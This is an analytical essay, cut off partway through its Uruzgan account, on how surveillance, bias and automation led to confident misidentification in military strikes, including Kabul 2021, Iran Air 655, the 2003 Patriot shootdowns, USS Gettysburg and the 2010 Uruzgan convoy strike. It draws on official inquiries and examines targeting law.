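# How accumulated surveillance produces confident misidentification in automated targeting chains

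## How surveillance becomes a decision to strike

A targeting chain is the sequence of people and software that finds, identifies, approves and strikes a military target. Much of the work is watching. Drones film a car or a house, analysts describe what the film shows, and a commander decides whether the evidence justifies an attack. Watching for longer should reduce mistakes but does not always prevent them. In Kabul on 29 August 2021, a US team followed a white Toyota for eight hours, became reasonably certain that it was about to be used against the airport, and destroyed it with a missile. The car posed no threat, and the strike killed three men and seven children, according to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), a one-page summary of the official inquiry. General Kenneth McKenzie, the commander of U.S. Central Command, said in a published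 briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021) that this was "not a rushed strike" and that the team had checked what it saw against all available intelligence. The team was wrong about the car all day but grew more confident as it watched.

### One vehicle, from tip to missile

An imagined case helps show where such confidence comes from. Insurgents in a city are preparing a rocket attack, and a plumber there drives a blue pickup. *Joint Publication 3-60* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018), a manual of US targeting doctrine, divides the handling of such a vehicle into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

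The process starts when an informant reports rockets in a blue pickup near a certain house. The intelligence officer who takes the report knows whether this informant has been right before, and could guess how many blue pickups the city has. The drone crew receives only the message "blue pickup, possible rockets, this street."

The crew finds a blue pickup on the street and keeps a camera on it. The footage shows the truck's position, route and stops, but little about the driver, who appears as a small figure filmed from far above without sound.

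A screener is an analyst who watches the surveillance video, possibly from another continent, and reports what it shows. When two men slide long tubes into the truck bed, the screener types that two adult males are loading tubes, "poss rockets". The qualifier "poss", short for "possible", is easily lost in a handoff, when information passes from one person or program to another.

The strike cell, the team that combines video with intelligence and directs the strike, has the screener's messages, the live picture and the original tip. Because the tip mentioned rockets, the cell interprets the tubes as rockets. On that basis it declares positive identification, the required judgement that an object is a lawful military target.

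The Joint Chiefs of Staff list positive identification as a product of the "fix" step, and the positively identified target then goes into the "track" step, where the long watching happens. They allow the steps to repeat and run in parallel, and they want identification to continue through the engagement. But the only reason they give in the tracking step for returning to an earlier one is that the sensors have lost the target. A crew that loses the pickup behind a building has to identify it again, but the tracking step includes no comparable instruction for a crew that sees the pickup stop at a school and wonders why.

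Staff then check that the target fits the commander's guidance, that the law and the rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force) permit the attack, and that the target is not on the no-strike list, a register of protected places such as hospitals and schools. A military lawyer sees the strike cell's account of the facts, and sometimes the video, and gives an opinion on whether those facts allow a strike. That opinion does not help if the facts are wrong. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* argues that a legal review that started from outdated intelligence data would not have exposed the error in a 2026 strike on an Iranian school.

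The commander gets the shortest summary, for example that the vehicle has been identified, the lawyer is satisfied, no civilians are in view, and the vehicle will reach the main road in ten minutes. The commander judges the risk and authorises the strike, and the crew then release the weapon. The crew are the last people able to notice anything new, such as a child walking up to the vehicle, and they may have only seconds to act on it.

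By now several people and teams have agreed that the plumber is an insurgent, but their agreement rests on one tip and one video feed. Observations that share a source or an interpretation are dependent evidence, and they count for less than the same number of independent observations. Nobody was assigned to argue that the tubes were pipes. A group with that job is called a red team, and none of the six steps requires one.

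### How much time the team has

A warehouse would go through deliberate targeting, in which staffs identify a target well ahead, build a folder on it, vet it and put it on a list. The strike follows at a set time or on call. This leaves time for every check, but the danger is that the information may be old. An analyst may have written the entry years ago, and the people who plan the strike may see only a building with a label.

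Dynamic targeting covers targets that staffs did not schedule, usually within the current 24 hours. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general standards of diligence as for scheduled targets, but concede that staffs might not describe these targets in the same detail before a strike. A single aircraft with a camera and a missile can sometimes carry out every step, from finding a target to engaging it, with a much shorter approval process.

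If the strike cell believes that the plumber is minutes from firing, it can treat a strike as self-defence. Other rules of engagement then apply, and the cell asks whether people will die if it waits, rather than whether he belongs on a list. McKenzie described the Kabul strike as self-defence and said that later strikes in Afghanistan would probably have to meet a higher standard. He also said that his forces had lacked the time to develop a pattern of life, meaning a record of someone's movements and habits from which analysts infer who the person is or what he intends. A man who visits the same supply depot every morning and different houses every afternoon looks like a tradesman after two weeks of watching, but a single afternoon shows only that he visits a lot of houses. McKenzie's two remarks are therefore compatible, because his forces could watch a car for eight hours and still have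 too little time to learn who was driving it.

### What the law requires

The main treaty rules are in *Additional Protocol I* of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 requires constant care to spare civilians, and planners and commanders must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. Even after approving an attack, they must cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Under Article 50, if there is doubt whether someone is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one. Article 52 creates a similar presumption for houses, schools and places of worship.

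The United States is not a party to the treaty, though many lawyers regard the duty to verify as binding on every state by custom. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual long denied that customary law requires a presumption of civilian status. Caroline Krass, then the Defense Department's General Counsel, announced a revision in the Lieber Institute's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023). Commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information "indicates" otherwise, but that word, quoted in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, does not set a level of proof.

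Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the law of targeting*, examined the treaty's drafting conference and found that the delegates had left the meaning of "doubt" unsettled. States have always attacked some targets despite doubt, and the British manual applies the presumption of civilian status only when there is "substantial doubt".

US forces have filled the gap with the phrase "reasonable certainty". A Joint Chiefs document quoted in Just Security's *"Reasonable Certainty" vs "Near Certainty" in Military Targeting* defines positive identification as the reasonable certainty that an object of attack is a legitimate military target, with no numerical threshold. Lieutenant Colonel John Merriam, whom the article also quotes, treats reasonableness as a flexible standard. It may approach certainty at a high headquarters with time and ample intelligence, while a soldier who must decide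 at once needs much less. That flexibility is sensible as law, but nobody in a strike cell can tell from the phrase whether they need to be 60 per cent sure or 95, and two officers can both report reasonable certainty and mean different things.

Several scholars have tried to be more exact, and Schmitt and Schauss review their proposals. Geoffrey Corn borrows tiers of proof from US search-and-seizure law: reasonable suspicion for enemy troops and equipment, probable cause for objects that normally have a civilian use, and a preponderance of evidence for civilians who have joined the fighting. Schmitt and Schauss themselves prefer a balance, in which an attack becomes lawful when

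$$V_{DE} \cdot P_{DE} > V_{UH} \cdot P_{UH}$$

Here $V_{DE}$ is the value of the attacker's desired effect and $P_{DE}$ is the probability of achieving it. $V_{UH}$ is the weight of unintended harm to civilians and $P_{UH}$ is its probability. $P_{DE}$ is the product of the probability that the identification is right, the probability that the weapon does the intended damage, and the strength of the link between that damage and the desired effect.

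Suppose the weapon cannot fail, destroying the pickup would certainly stop the rockets, and nobody but the driver is in range. If $p$ is the probability that the identification is right, the attack passes when $V_{DE} \cdot p > V_{UH} \cdot (1-p)$. If the two values are equal, $p$ must exceed one half. If the attacker thinks stopping the rockets is worth ten times the harm of a mistaken killing, $p$ only has to exceed one in eleven, or about 9 per cent.

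Schmitt and Schauss warn against using the formula as a calculator, and they accept that speculation is never enough. Adil Haque, whom they also discuss, sets a much higher minimum. He requires the evidence for a lawful target to clearly outweigh the evidence against, and he requires more certainty as the target's value falls, because he holds that killing an innocent person is worse than sparing a dangerous one who may kill. Nine per cent would fail his test. The arithmetic still shows that any standard that varies with the stakes has an awkward effect, because a frightening tip counts as evidence that the pickup is dangerous and also lowers the amount of evidence the team needs.

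A team can also be completely wrong without breaking the law, at least as US authorities apply it. Those authorities judge a commander by whether he held a reasonable, good-faith view based on the information available at the time. The Kabul inquiry found that the assessment of the car was inaccurate, but it found no violation of the law of war.

### Two biases, and the software

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek or interpret evidence so that it fits what one already believes. When the blue pickup stops at four houses in an afternoon, a screener who has read the tip sees the driver as visiting members of a cell. Plenty of innocent drivers make four stops too, so the observation has a low likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. The stops should therefore have changed the screener's belief very little.

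Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other available evidence. If detection software labels the tubes in a truck bed "launcher", a screener who can also see a bathtub there may still report a launcher.

Armed forces increasingly use decision-support systems in targeting. This software combines data and proposes or ranks targets for people to approve. The Pentagon's Project Maven, which began in 2017, at first only detected objects in drone footage. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that its successor, the Maven Smart System, merges radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, and electronic communications into one picture. Commanders can use it to generate lists of targets by type, rank them by importance, and choose a unit and a weapon from the same screen.

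Each of these functions can hide something from the next person. A detector's label leaves out the blur that made the detection hard. A merged picture may present one informant's information as two reports. A high rank means that a target would matter if it were real, but a tired officer can take the rank as a sign that it is real. Stored labels are perhaps the worst for planned strikes, because a ten-year-old entry can look exactly like one from last week. Klare quotes Nilza Amaral, a researcher at the think tank Chatham House, who fears that human approval could become "a mere formality". However, Marguiles (2025), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, cites legal scholarship arguing that the duty of constant care includes efforts to use new technology, including AI, to give planners more information. Merging could also bring up a school's website next to the old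 label, if somebody builds the system to do so.

### What an official investigation can show

Much of what outsiders know about mistakes inside targeting chains comes from investigations by the armed forces that made them. The US Army usually conducts an AR 15-6 investigation, a formal administrative inquiry named after the regulation that governs it. A commander appoints an officer, who collects documents and statements and reports back. For the Kabul strike, the Secretary of Defense ordered an inquiry by the Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said.

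Investigators of this kind can get evidence that reporters cannot. According to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021), Said's team reviewed the data and intelligence that the strike team had used, along with its communications, and interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of them directly involved. Recordings and message logs are the best of this evidence because they can show what each person had on screen at a given minute. Interviews are weaker evidence of how confident people were at the time, because witnesses testify after learning the outcome, and perhaps with their careers at stake.

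The public gets much less. Said's report is classified, and The Intercept (2021) noted that he did not share specific intelligence with the public. The one-page summary attributes the deaths to execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. It omits his conclusion, recorded by Marguiles, that a lack of high-resolution video also played a role. Anyone with only the summary would blame the team's reasoning and not consider the quality of the video it relied on. Army reports that are released often have names, intelligence and procedures blacked out. ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), the services' detailed manual for strikes on moving and fleeting targets, also has restricted distribution, so an outsider often cannot check whether a team followed its own procedures.

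An armed force that investigates itself also decides the scope of the investigation. Said advised reporters not to draw conclusions about the whole drone programme from a "very unique" strike. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* called his findings narrow and argued that his own account raised questions about the programme's basic methods. The Department of Defense conceded that its first reviews of the strike had "failed to accurately assess all the facts". After the strike on the Iranian school in 2026, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights and several UN special rapporteurs called for an independent investigation. Just Security interprets that call as a judgement that an inquiry by the responsible party is not enough when so many civilians have died.

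## Iran Air 655 in 1988 and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Air-defence crews have only minutes to decide, while drone teams have hours, but air-defence crews can leave much better records. The computers on a modern warship log every radar track, identification signal and button press. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. The ship's computer had tracked the airliner correctly since take-off, but the crew misread or ignored the data. In 2003 the computer of a US Patriot missile battery labelled a British jet as a missile, and the crew accepted the label.

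### Seven minutes aboard USS Vincennes

The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructs the engagement from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony. The Vincennes had been firing at Iranian gunboats since 06:43 Greenwich time. Captain Will Rogers directed the fight from the combat information center, a room of radar consoles, and had reasons to expect an air attack too. About a week earlier, Iran had moved at least one F-14 fighter to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military and civil aircraft shared. Intelligence officers had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend, and an Iraqi aircraft had hit another US warship, the USS Stark, the year before.

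At 06:47 the radar detected Flight 655 over the runway at Bandar Abbas, 47 nautical miles away. Ships were under a standing order to label every aircraft that took off from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", and an operator gave Flight 655 that label. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the officer coordinating air defence had a sailor check the airline schedule, but the sailor did not find the flight. The room was dark, Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones, and the airliner had left late.

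The F-14 label came from an identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which sends a radio query that an aircraft's transponder answers automatically with a code. Flight 655 answered throughout with a Mode III code, which both civil and military aircraft use. Several of the crew already thought they had heard the ship's signals-intelligence room report an F-14, though the man on duty there denied it. At 06:50 the identification supervisor saw on his console a Mode II code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s, and he announced a possible F-14.

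The operator's console received replies from only one distance at a time. He selected the airliner as it took off from Bandar Abbas and did not change the setting for almost 90 seconds, so the console was still set to the airport's distance as the airliner flew away. Fogarty concluded that the Mode II code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground there, because atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far. The ship's main tracking system never attached a Mode II code to the airliner.

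Within a minute an operator had tagged the track "F-14" on a large display. The officer advising Rogers on air defence radioed the task force commander that an Iranian F-14 was approaching and that the ship would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away. The commander agreed, but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. He had no usable live data link and could not check the identification himself. One officer in the room jumped up and called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard.

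The Vincennes first reported the airliner as track 4474, while the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles to the east, reported it as 4131. The computer matched the two reports, kept 4131 and dropped 4474. At 06:51 the British destroyer HMS Manchester used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. A minute later someone on the Vincennes called up that track for five seconds, when its speed was 448 knots. Crew members later remembered the airliner doing about 445 or 450 knots, although its recorded speed never went much above 380.

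Fogarty ruled out a fault in which the data link gives two aircraft the same number at once, but not the simpler mistake of a person asking about the old number and getting the wrong aircraft's speed. The similar speeds may also be a coincidence.

Fogarty counted five radio warnings from the ship on a military distress frequency, which airliners do not normally monitor, and four on the international one, which they can. The messages addressed an "unidentified Iranian aircraft" or an "Iranian F-14" and gave a course and speed, but Fogarty conceded that a pilot could not easily tell which aircraft the ship meant. He thought the airline crew were probably too busy with the climb and with air traffic control to listen to the distress frequency. Silence was weak evidence of an attack, because an attacking pilot would ignore the warnings and a busy airline pilot might not hear them. Rogers nevertheless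 listed it among his reasons for firing.

Rogers held his fire at 20 miles because the ship had detected no radar emissions from the aircraft. While he waited, one of his two guns jammed, and he ordered a full turn at 30 knots to bring the other to bear, which threw equipment around the room. An operator pressed the button requesting missile guidance more than twenty times without effect, because the air-defence coordinator had not completed the authorisation. At 06:54:05, with the aircraft about ten miles away, Rogers turned the firing key. Two missiles hit Flight 655 at 13,500 feet, inside its assigned air corridor and still climbing.

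### The descent that never happened

In the last minute Rogers heard that the aircraft was losing height and gaining speed. The tapes show a continuous climb. These are some of the differences between the recorded altitudes and what crew members later told Fogarty:

| Distance from the ship | Recorded altitude | What a crew member recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
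| 12 nautical miles | 12,370 feet | Hearing that it had dropped 5,000 to 6,000 feet |
| 10 nautical miles | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |

The large displays in front of Rogers could not show altitude. Operators read it from small text panels on their own consoles and reported it over an internal voice circuit. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, made most of these reports. He was sure he was tracking an F-14 and worried that the gunboats were distracting everyone, and he called out updates in every gap on the circuit until, by some accounts, he was yelling. The altitudes that reached Rogers were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away, after which the petty officer reported a descent.

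Fogarty offered two kinds of explanation. First, the petty officer may have called out only the range, which was falling, and listeners may have taken it for altitude, or he may have swapped the two numbers as he read them. Second, a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, whom Fogarty consulted because the tapes and the testimony disagreed so badly, proposed "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who has settled on a story unconsciously distorts new data to fit it. This goes further than the usual examples of confirmation bias. A screener who takes four innocent stops for suspicious ones has still counted the stops correctly, but the petty officer reported the opposite of what his panel showed.

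The evidence for scenario fulfillment is suggestive at best. The two specialists arrived after the hearing had closed, and a swapped number would explain the same reports without a psychological theory. Some of the memories may also date from after the shot. Fogarty traced one man's figure of 7,800 feet to the falling wreckage, which passed that height 33 seconds after the missile hit. However, the theory does explain why the crew mistakenly saw an attack and why nobody corrected the error. In October 1988 psychologists made a similar argument to the House Armed Services Committee, testifying that expectations can distort perception under stress and that existing research on judgement and display design could have helped prevent the shootdown.

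Three other watchstanders supported the report of a descent, but Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his endorsement of the US Department of Defense report that they may not have reached that view independently. One man who heard about the descent had no altitude reading on his console. The officer advising Rogers had the altitude on the console in front of him but did not look at it. He testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he had worked with and trusted. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought this officer's last report, that an aircraft was descending rapidly towards the ship, may have been pivotal.

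### Whether the errors mattered

Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer, but concluded that he had acted prudently on the information he had and that no one in the Navy had been negligent. Crowe went further and argued that the mistakes had not decided the outcome. He reasoned that without the F-14 report the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. In Crowe's view, Rogers had every right to connect it with the gunboats until somebody proved otherwise, which nobody did. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that Crowe told reporters much the same.

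Crowe's argument defends the captain but makes the procedure look worse. If the crew would have fired at an unidentified aircraft anyway, then an airliner that took off late, flew its normal route and missed a radio call had almost no way to survive. Fogarty listed sixteen reasons behind Rogers's decision, and many would have applied to any aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas that morning, including the warnings about the holiday weekend, the memory of the Stark, the weapons an F-14 can carry and the possibility of a suicide attack. Fogarty even listed the lack of radar emissions, which had made Rogers hesitate, on the grounds that F-14s can fly with their radar off.

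The captain of the Sides watched the same aircraft and judged it harmless, partly because it would not pass close to his ship. Rogers did not have that reason, but the captain's other reasons applied equally to the Vincennes: F-14s were poorly suited to attacking ships, the aircraft was emitting no radar signals, and earlier flights had been harmless. Unlike Rogers, he was not in a gun battle and had more attention to spare.

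Critics questioned the inquiry's independence and objected to what it left out. Fogarty was on the staff of Central Command, which was responsible for the ships he was investigating. David Carlson, the captain of the Sides, later wrote that the Vincennes had been looking for a fight. In 1992 *Newsweek* and *Nightline* reported that the cruiser had been inside Iranian territorial waters, although it had radioed the airliner that it was in international waters. Crowe acknowledged the ship's position and denied a cover-up.

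The official American position changed little. President Reagan called the shooting a "proper defensive action" on the day it happened, in a statement kept by the Reagan Library (1988), and Crowe later held Iran principally responsible for letting an airliner fly into a battle. The Secretary of Defense ordered Crist to withdraw an administrative censure of one officer, according to a memorandum accompanying the US Department of Defense report. In 1996 the United States settled a case that Iran brought at the International Court of Justice and agreed to pay the victims' families, without accepting legal liability.

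Fogarty and Crist were more self-critical in their technical recommendations. Fogarty wanted an option to show altitude on the large displays and to have the IFF console follow the selected aircraft automatically. Crist ordered a correction to the rule that classified every aircraft from Iran as an assumed enemy.

### The Tornado and the Patriot's label

A Patriot battery combines a radar, a control station and missile launchers. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles and had no assigned role against aircraft. They could, however, defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. The Patriot's computer classified objects by their flight profile and other characteristics, including whether they answered an IFF query.

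The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British Board of Inquiry's findings on a Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait late on 22 March 2003. The aircraft had just started its descent, at about 18,000 feet, when its flight path met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many types of such missile available worldwide. The Board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

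The battery's crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no answer. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired. The aircraft's pilot and navigator died instantly.

The Board concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had tested its encrypted Mode 4 before the engines started, and a British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had logged no problem. But the Board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had responded to any query during the flight. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the Patriot battery, which the Board considered a contributory factor. If the whole transponder had lost power, though, Mode 1 would not have worked either.

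A correct IFF reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, and it gets weaker the more often friendly transponders fail. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Mode 4 IFF had performed "very poorly" in Iraq and that many training exercises had already shown the same weakness. Its members were puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The Patriot crew treated silence as a sign of an enemy when the armed forces had reason to know that friendly aircraft were often silent too.

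The crew also had little other information. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only by radio, through a neighbouring battery. The Board of Inquiry thought a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly even without a working transponder. Instructors had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the training had focused on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms.

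Longer observation would probably have saved the Tornado. The Board believed that if the Patriot crew had waited, the aircraft's path would have changed and the computer would have reclassified it. The crew of the Vincennes also gained information as the airliner came closer, since a steady climb to 13,000 feet looks less and less like an attack, but they did not use it. Extra time helps when the next observation can distinguish a threat from a harmless aircraft and someone is still willing to change the classification. The Patriot crew could not safely assume they had that time, because a real missile would have hit them while they waited.

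The American and British inquiries emphasized different causes. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a military news report, gives Central Command's view that the transponder failure led the Patriot system to misidentify the aircraft, and that the Patriot crew followed existing procedures and were not negligent. The British Board agreed that the crew had obeyed the rules of engagement, but it listed the rules themselves, the classification criteria, the training and the planning of aircraft routes as contributory factors. The Tornado had flown the published return route, whose planners had not taken the positions of the Patriot batteries into account.

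### Forty-one thousand flights and nine missiles

Less than two weeks later, on 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, as he returned to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004). According to the Defense Science Board, the system had this time classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. The Board's public summary does not explain how this error occurred, and according to the summary, investigators often lacked the data to establish exact causes. In a third incident, an American fighter pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site.

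The Patriots had also done their main job well, engaging all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight certain successes and one probable one. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, which the panel described as a ratio of 4,000 friendly flights to each enemy missile. With about 60 Patriot units operating, there were millions of opportunities for a unit to observe a friendly aircraft.

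Suppose there were three million such observations, and the system had a one-in-a-million chance of a false missile label each time. The expected number of false labels would be

$$3{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 3$$

and the chance of at least one would be about 95 per cent. The same ratio affects how far a crew should trust a label. One false alarm in every 4,500 flights would have produced about as many imaginary missiles as there were real ones. An engineer could reasonably call a system with that error rate very accurate, and a crew who had seen it work could reasonably trust it, yet half of its alarms would be false.

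The Patriot's largely automatic operation suited the heavy missile attacks it was built for. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control, with new software, displays and training to support it. The Vincennes case is a reason for caution about that remedy, because the ship's operators had plenty of control and used it to replace a correct altitude with a wrong one. More control would have helped the Patriot crew only if they could also check the label against another source, such as a headquarters that knew where the Tornado was. The panel also asked for better links between air-defence systems and for protected return corridors for friendly aircraft, which would work even when an operator and a transponder both failed.

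### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two American F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew of one jet ejected before the missile reached it. The other missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. The Gettysburg uses Aegis, the same family of combat system as the Vincennes. The Gettysburg's crew had spent the night defending against missiles and drones from the Houthis, the armed group that controls much of Yemen, and mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles.

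This time the ship's electronic picture was wrong as well. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports the Navy investigation's finding that Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had failed for about three hours that evening. The IFF system had been unreliable for weeks. The watch team believed that both were working and that every friendly aircraft had already landed. Someone tagged the two jets "unknown" instead of "friendly". Investigators blamed "expectation and false belief" and distractions on watch.

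The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* recounts that the people on watch did not know the IFF system was down, because earlier failures had not been properly reported up the chain of command. The lack of a friendly reply therefore looked to them like information about the aircraft, though it would have meant very little to an operator who knew his own receiver was broken. The crew had also reduced their radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and a radar plane overhead was having trouble with its own radar.

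Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that investigators criticised the Gettysburg's crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology and failing to voice concerns. The Navy's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), mentions a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser", meaning that subordinates did not press their objections. The ship had sailed with the carrier's group for only seven of the previous 45 days, so its crew had little practice working with the aircraft they were meant to protect.

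The carrier group was slow to correct the error even after the evidence arrived. Air Force Times reports that the group's lawyer was the first on its staff to see a serious problem, when he noticed friendly markings on something the ship had identified as a missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the group's watch did not give the order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The Gettysburg had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

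The 2024 investigators judged the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", and the Navy relieved him of command. The investigators considered all the information available to him and held that he could have understood and reduced the faults in his equipment and crew. Fogarty had judged Rogers by what Rogers's team told him. Rogers might have been judged more harshly by the 2024 standard, since the correct altitude was on a console beside him. He would still have had a stronger excuse than the 2024 captain, because he was in a gun battle and had under four minutes to decide.

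The Gettysburg repeated several of the faults seen in 1988 and 2003. Its crew expected an attack, trusted the IFF system too much, and had weak links to others who had better information. Navy officials told The War Zone that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet, and that the service had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies and begun 15 training initiatives. The software fixes can remove known causes of a false "unknown", but they do less to help a crew that has already decided all its own aircraft are on deck.

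## Uruzgan, February 2010: a convoy watched for hours

On 21 February 2010, US forces in Afghanistan followed three vehicles for almost four hours, mistook them for a Taliban force on its way to attack, and destroyed them with two Army helicopters. The vehicles carried more than 30 civilians, who were travelling together because they were afraid of the Taliban. Most were Hazaras, a minority the Taliban had long persecuted. Some of the passengers were men going to look for work in Iran, some were students returning to university, and others had medical appointments.

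The number of dead is uncertain. Holder's *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (2021) reports that village elders named 23 people, while US investigators could identify only 15 or 16. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) gives up to 23 killed and 12 injured. The Army paid compensation for 23 deaths.

Major General Timothy McHale led the AR 15-6 investigation, and his file runs to more than 2,000 pages. Its best-known document is the transcript of what a Predator drone's crew said to each other and over the radio, which the Los Angeles Times obtained and published as *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (2011). The transcript leaves out most of the typed messages and everything said inside the command posts. The geographer Derek Gregory worked through the whole file for *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, published on Geographical Imaginations.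 He thinks that relying on the transcript has led critics to blame mainly, and sometimes only, the drone crew.

### Who could see what

At about 3 a.m. a 12-man US Special Forces team landed near the village of Khod with some 50 Afghan police and soldiers to look for a bomb factory. They could not start the search until daylight. While they waited, they intercepted Taliban radio messages calling on fighters to gather and surround them. The team's captain was the ground force commander, who would decide on any strike. An Air Force sergeant beside him served as air controller, directing the supporting aircraft by radio.

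| People | Place | Video of the vehicles | Contact with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator crew | Nevada | The clearest available | Radio to the air controller, typed chat with the screeners |
| Screeners | Florida | Poorer copy | Typed chat with the Predator crew and Kandahar |
| Ground force commander and air controller | Khod | None | Radio to aircraft, satellite link to Kandahar |
| Special Forces command post | Kandahar | Poorer copy | Typed chat, satellite link to Khod |
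| Higher Special Forces headquarters | Bagram | Poorer copy | Telephone to Kandahar |
| Helicopter crews | A base near Tarin Kowt | None until they arrived | Radio to the air controller |

The commander had left his portable video receiver behind because it was awkward to carry and worked badly in the mountains. He therefore knew only what the Predator pilot told him about the vehicles, and the pilot did not know that the commander couldn't see the video. The screeners, who had the most training in reading the video, could not speak to the commander.

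### The first half hour

At 04:54 the crew of an AC-130 gunship found the vehicles five to six kilometres north of the troops, driving south. The air controller answered that "those vehicles are bad" and that he would have to work on "trying to get enough to engage". His only evidence was the direction of travel and the intercepted messages.

The messages were good evidence that Taliban fighters were in the area but very weak evidence about these vehicles, because the team could not tell where the messages came from. Fighters would have been calling for reinforcements whether or not Hazara families were driving past. The commander nevertheless told McHale that every message had been followed by "an equal ground reaction". With dozens of people to watch and a steady stream of messages, he was almost certain to find matches.

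The commander first wanted the gunship to fire in front of the vehicles to block their way. Its crew could not see who was inside and suggested that the Predator take a look. The air controller agreed and put off the warning fire, explaining that "we would really like to take out those trucks". Holder argues that this gave the Predator crew the task of finding weapons that would permit an attack the team already wanted. Within minutes of the Predator's arrival, its pilot reported "definite tactical movement", although he could not identify any weapons.

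The team still could not attack under the rules of engagement. At 05:22 the air controller conceded that the rules "don't fit", because the vehicles were far away and nobody had confirmed a weapon. The gunship ran low on fuel and left at 05:34.

### Children

Two minutes later the screeners typed that at least one child was near one of the vehicles, and soon afterwards that there were two children. The Predator's sensor operator, who aimed the camera, swore and doubted that anyone would have children out at that hour. The pilot complained that the screeners should have written "possible child". He then told the air controller that the screeners were reporting "two possible children".

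The pilot added "possible" to a screener's report of a child, weakening evidence of innocence, whereas the plumber's imaginary pickup became more threatening when somebody dropped "poss" from a report of rockets. The pilot told McHale that his crew added the word whenever they were unsure of a screener's call. An intelligence sergeant later insisted that all such calls had been "possible" ones, but Gregory points out in Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* that the messages the sergeant read out to McHale did not contain the word. The lead screener, a civilian contractor, said she had to be completely comfortable with a call before she made it, so her unqualified report of a child deserved more weight than the crew gave it.

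At 05:40 the screeners reported a man helping a child into the back of an SUV. The crew saw what looked like a scuffle at the pickup, and the pilot radioed a report of "potential use of human shields" without consulting the screeners. It is unclear whether both reports describe the same moment.

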